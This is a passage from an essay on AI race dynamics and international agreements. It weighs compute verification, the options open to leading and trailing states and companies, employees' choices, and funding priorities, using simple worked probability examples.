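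This would make it safer to try an agreement, because neither side could use the deal to prepare a much faster race. However, a government planning to cheat would look for ways to disable the switches, and improved algorithms would remain even if the chips were lost. The planners estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. They also estimate that the first verification hardware would cost only single-digit billions of dollars, so if they are even roughly right, money isn't the main obstacle.

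Influence can prepare for an agreement or replace it. Evaluators who work inside a company gain skills and contacts that an inspection agency would need. But a voluntary promise may persuade legislators that they don't have to act. Someone who wants an agreement should therefore favor forms of influence that also make an agreement easier to check, such as a reporting rule that produces reports an inspector could later use.

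### What each kind of actor can do

A leading state has the most options, and it can start talks and build defenses before settling how dangerous AI is. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that AI breakthroughs will spread quickly to America's rivals, so Washington has to turn each one into lasting security before it spreads. That is another reason to use a lead for defense and verification.

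*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on deterring AI-fueled conflict and making its AI ecosystem more resilient. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that countries can become unpredictable when they act on fears about what AGI might do. Officials feed those fears when they talk about total victory, and they could stop talking that way.

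A trailing state has more to gain from an agreement, because it would probably lose a race. It also has fewer secrets that the leader would want to steal, so it risks less by opening its laboratories to inspectors first. It will need to offer something like this, because the leader has good reason to suspect it would use a pause to catch up. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) suggests that the United States and China start with dangers neither can manage alone, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, and build on their November 2024 agreement that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A narrow deal like this gives each side some evidence of whether the other keeps its word, though it doesn't limit self-improvement.

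Smaller countries may not care much which of the two powers wins. If a country values a safe win by either one equally, racing gives it 70% of that value and a successful agreement 90%. It should therefore support any attempt at an agreement that doesn't raise the danger, however unlikely the attempt is to succeed. Its influence is limited, though. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, RAND's Matan Chorev explains that no emerging power has the full combination of chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy needed for frontier AI, so these countries will fall further behind the great powers. But the great powers will still depend on others for resources, inputs and markets. A country that provides one of these can ask for safety conditions in return, preferably together with other providers so that the great power can't switch to one that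 asks for none. Countries that have none of these to offer could host inspectors, or data centers like those in the Mongolia and Canada example.

A leading company should consider which rival it is racing. If its nearest competitor is another American developer with similar safeguards, v should be close to 1. At v = 0.95, the threshold for seeking an agreement in the example is only about 4%. Competition with China, which executives often cite to defend racing, is a poor reason to race another American company. The leading company can publish how fast its research is going, say how much of its lead it would give up for safety, and lobby for limits that also apply to its competitors.

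A trailing company could drop out of the race for the frontier, much as OpenAI promised in its Charter. If a company has a 10% chance of winning and sets v at 0.95, it should leave if doing so would reduce the overall risk of catastrophe by even half a percentage point. If it sets v at 0.5, because it thinks its competitors would use AI badly, leaving would have to cut the risk by seven percentage points. Many companies in this position will persuade themselves that the lower v is right. They could check their estimate by asking outsiders who don't own shares in the company. A company that leaves the frontier can still sell products built on other developers' models, or make tools for testing and securing them.

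An employee's choice depends a lot on what their employer would do under pressure. Safety research inside the company makes most sense for someone who thinks alignment is hard but solvable and that managers will use the results. If managers would ignore the results, preparing evidence for regulators or working for an outside evaluator may do more. It helps to list reasons to leave in advance, such as the company dropping a particular safeguard, and to show the list to a trusted friend. People get used to gradual changes, and an employee with valuable shares has a strong incentive to find each one acceptable.

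Funders can pay for work that no company or government has much reason to do. Larsen (2026) observes in *Plan A*, a post on further research, that nobody has publicly worked through the competing proposals in nearly as much concrete detail as AI Futures Project's own. He wants to see many rival scenarios, because writing out a plan step by step can expose hidden difficulties. His team might do some of this work, so he has an interest in seeing it funded, but the suggestion is good. A funder could give some of the money to people who think Plan A is a mistake.

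In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarized arguments into concrete strategies. One of their goals is a global security architecture that keeps competing actors reasonably stable. A funder could ask people from opposing camps which verification tools or crisis plans they would both use, and pay for those first.

The worked example also gives a reason not to spread money evenly. If a government is already seeking an agreement with a 60% chance of success, reducing the risk of a race by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the chance of an agreement by two. But if the chance is only 20%, raising it to 30% achieves nothing, because the government will still prefer to race. A funder who thinks an agreement is far off should either make the race safer or back verification work ambitious enough to change the government's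 choice.
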